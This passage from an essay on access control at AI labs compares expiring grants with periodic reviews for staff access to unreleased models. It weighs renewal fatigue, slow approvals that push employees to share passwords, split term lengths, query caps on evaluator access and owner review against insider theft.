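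The formula suits open-ended work better than planned work. For a three-week test, with a stale day valued at one minute, it gives a term of about 14 days, so the researcher would have to renew partway through. A 30-day term would usually let her finish without renewing, and her approver can see from her request that 30 days is enough.

Accidental lapses are a reason for somewhat longer terms. If one renewal in ten comes late and the researcher loses an hour of work as a result, the average time lost per renewal rises from 5 minutes to 11, and the best term rises from 42 days to 63.

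Shortening terms is a bad response to thoughtless renewal, because shorter terms probably make people more careless. If holders renew half of their unneeded grants, each stale grant stays open longer, and the same calculation gives a term of 24 days instead of 42. If they renew 95 percent, it gives 7 days. But the calculation assumes that the renewal rate stays the same when terms get shorter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking people to reauthorize agents too often leads to fatigue and to broad approvals that the system stores. In a lab with 30-day terms where holders renew half of their unneeded grants, a stale grant lasts 45 days. If the lab moves to weekly terms and holders start renewing 95 percent of unneeded grants, a stale grant lasts more than 130 days, and researchers have about four times as many forms to fill in.

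A lab with careless renewals would do better to change what its renewal form asks. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve almost every individual command but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. This suggests that people think harder about a whole piece of work than about one permission, though it is weak evidence because users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. The form could ask a researcher which projects she is still working on, and the lab could let her grants for the others lapse. The form shouldn't have a button that selects every project.

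### Delays and workarounds

A company can make stale access worse by making access slow to get back. Of the 118 employees whose interviews Bartsch studied, 75 mentioned problems with permissions. Missing access came up 40 times and excessive access 16 times. Interviewees mentioned people getting around the controls 58 times, and 21 of those mentions involved sharing passwords. One interviewee explained that staff who needed temporary access used workarounds because setting it up took so long, and another said a request could take months.

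The interviews are more than a decade old and concern an ordinary large company. Bartsch cautions that the counts aren't representative, because the interviewees may have been self-selected. The interviews were also about requests for new permissions, while a renewal could take a minute if the company keeps the earlier approval on file. Still, expiry turns one request into many, and each can go wrong in the ways the interviewees described.

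Slow approval probably also makes people renew more. A researcher who can regain access to a model in ten minutes has little reason to renew just in case, but if it takes two weeks, she has a good reason to. So a lab that wants fewer thoughtless renewals should start by making approval fast.

Faster approval can lead to worse decisions, as a comparison of two systems at the multinational shows. To request access to shared network folders, employees filled in forms that both their manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. For SharePoint, a Microsoft system for sharing documents, they clicked a link that emailed one local decision-maker. Problems with the procedure and their effects came up 59 times for the folders and 29 times for SharePoint. Problems with the decisions themselves came up 9 times for the folders and 23 times for SharePoint, partly because local decision-makers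 had less training. For a lab, this suggests using local approval for most unreleased models and a slower process involving the model's owner for the few most dangerous kinds of access.

### Mixed designs

Most labs could use expiry for some grants and review for others. Suppose that each of the 400 staff has one sensitive grant among their six, such as access to a helpful-only model, and that people renew half of the grants they don't need.

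| Arrangement | Decisions a year | Stale days, sensitive grant | Stale days, other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful quarterly reviews of everything | 9,600 | 73 | 73 |
| 30-day terms for everything | 29,200 | 45 | 45 |
| 30-day terms for the sensitive grant, 180-day terms for the rest | 8,900 | 45 | 270 |

The split arrangement requires slightly fewer decisions than the reviews and ends stale sensitive access sooner. It is much worse than careful reviews for the other five grants, but a company can partly compensate by removing access when people change teams. For the researcher who moved twice in 18 months, this would have removed all the unneeded access except what he got while on loan to a launch. A 30-day term on that grant could have removed most of the rest.

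Removing access when someone changes teams works best if the company knows which grants belonged to the old job. Kern (2026) describes a way to find out from the change histories that access systems already keep. At a large pharmaceutical technology producer, researchers looked for roles that people usually gained or lost when their department or job changed. They found 1,157 current roles that contradicted 20 of the strongest patterns. Company experts confirmed that these included likely cases of excess access, but didn't have time to check them all. A lab of 400 people has far fewer moves to learn from, and its teams may not last long enough for patterns to form. It could instead end all access that came with the old team after a two-week handover, and have the person who moved request anything she still needs.

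End dates also don't limit what someone can do before they arrive. For outside evaluators of AI companies, Gomez and colleagues suggest combining a time limit with a cap on the rate of queries. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI's decision to give Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of two models. The same cap on a researcher's grant would make the grant less useful to a thief. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a related limit on how many times an agent can use its authority. For a test with 5,000 questions, a company could end the grant after 6,000 queries or 30 days, whichever comes first. A researcher who finished early would have few queries left to misuse.

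Because end dates would remove most forgotten access, reviewers could concentrate on grants that holders keep renewing. The split arrangement would produce about 4,900 renewals of sensitive grants a year. If every third renewal went to the model's owner, the owners of several models would share about 31 a week. An owner with a handful of cases has time to ask what the researcher did with the model last month. Reviewers would also need to check any access without an end date, such as that of a safety researcher who has to be ready for incidents.

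Repeated requests can also show where people shouldn't need a grant at all. According to the security site ramimac.me, which lists companies that have used temporary access since 2015, request data shows where access recurs, so a company can reduce it.

### Where review does better

Expiry helps little when needs change slowly. An engineer who maintains the computers that run a lab's models may need the same access for five years. With 30-day terms, she would renew it about 60 times before her approver should refuse a request, and by then the approver would have stopped reading them. With a yearly review, her manager would make five decisions. If this kind of stale access does harm equivalent to losing only a few seconds a day, the formula for the best expiry term also gives more than a year.

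Reviewers can also spot dangerous combinations of grants and access through a second group, which a request to renew one grant doesn't show.

Expiry is weakest against a holder who wants to keep access for bad reasons. Someone who plans to sell a model's secrets is unlikely to forget to renew and can easily write a plausible sentence about unfinished work. The approver may be a friend or a manager who trusts them. A thief who controls the account can send the same request. To catch either, the company needs a reviewer who doesn't rely on the explanation in the request. This could perhaps be the model's owner, who can check the stated project against its records and read the prompts sent from the account.
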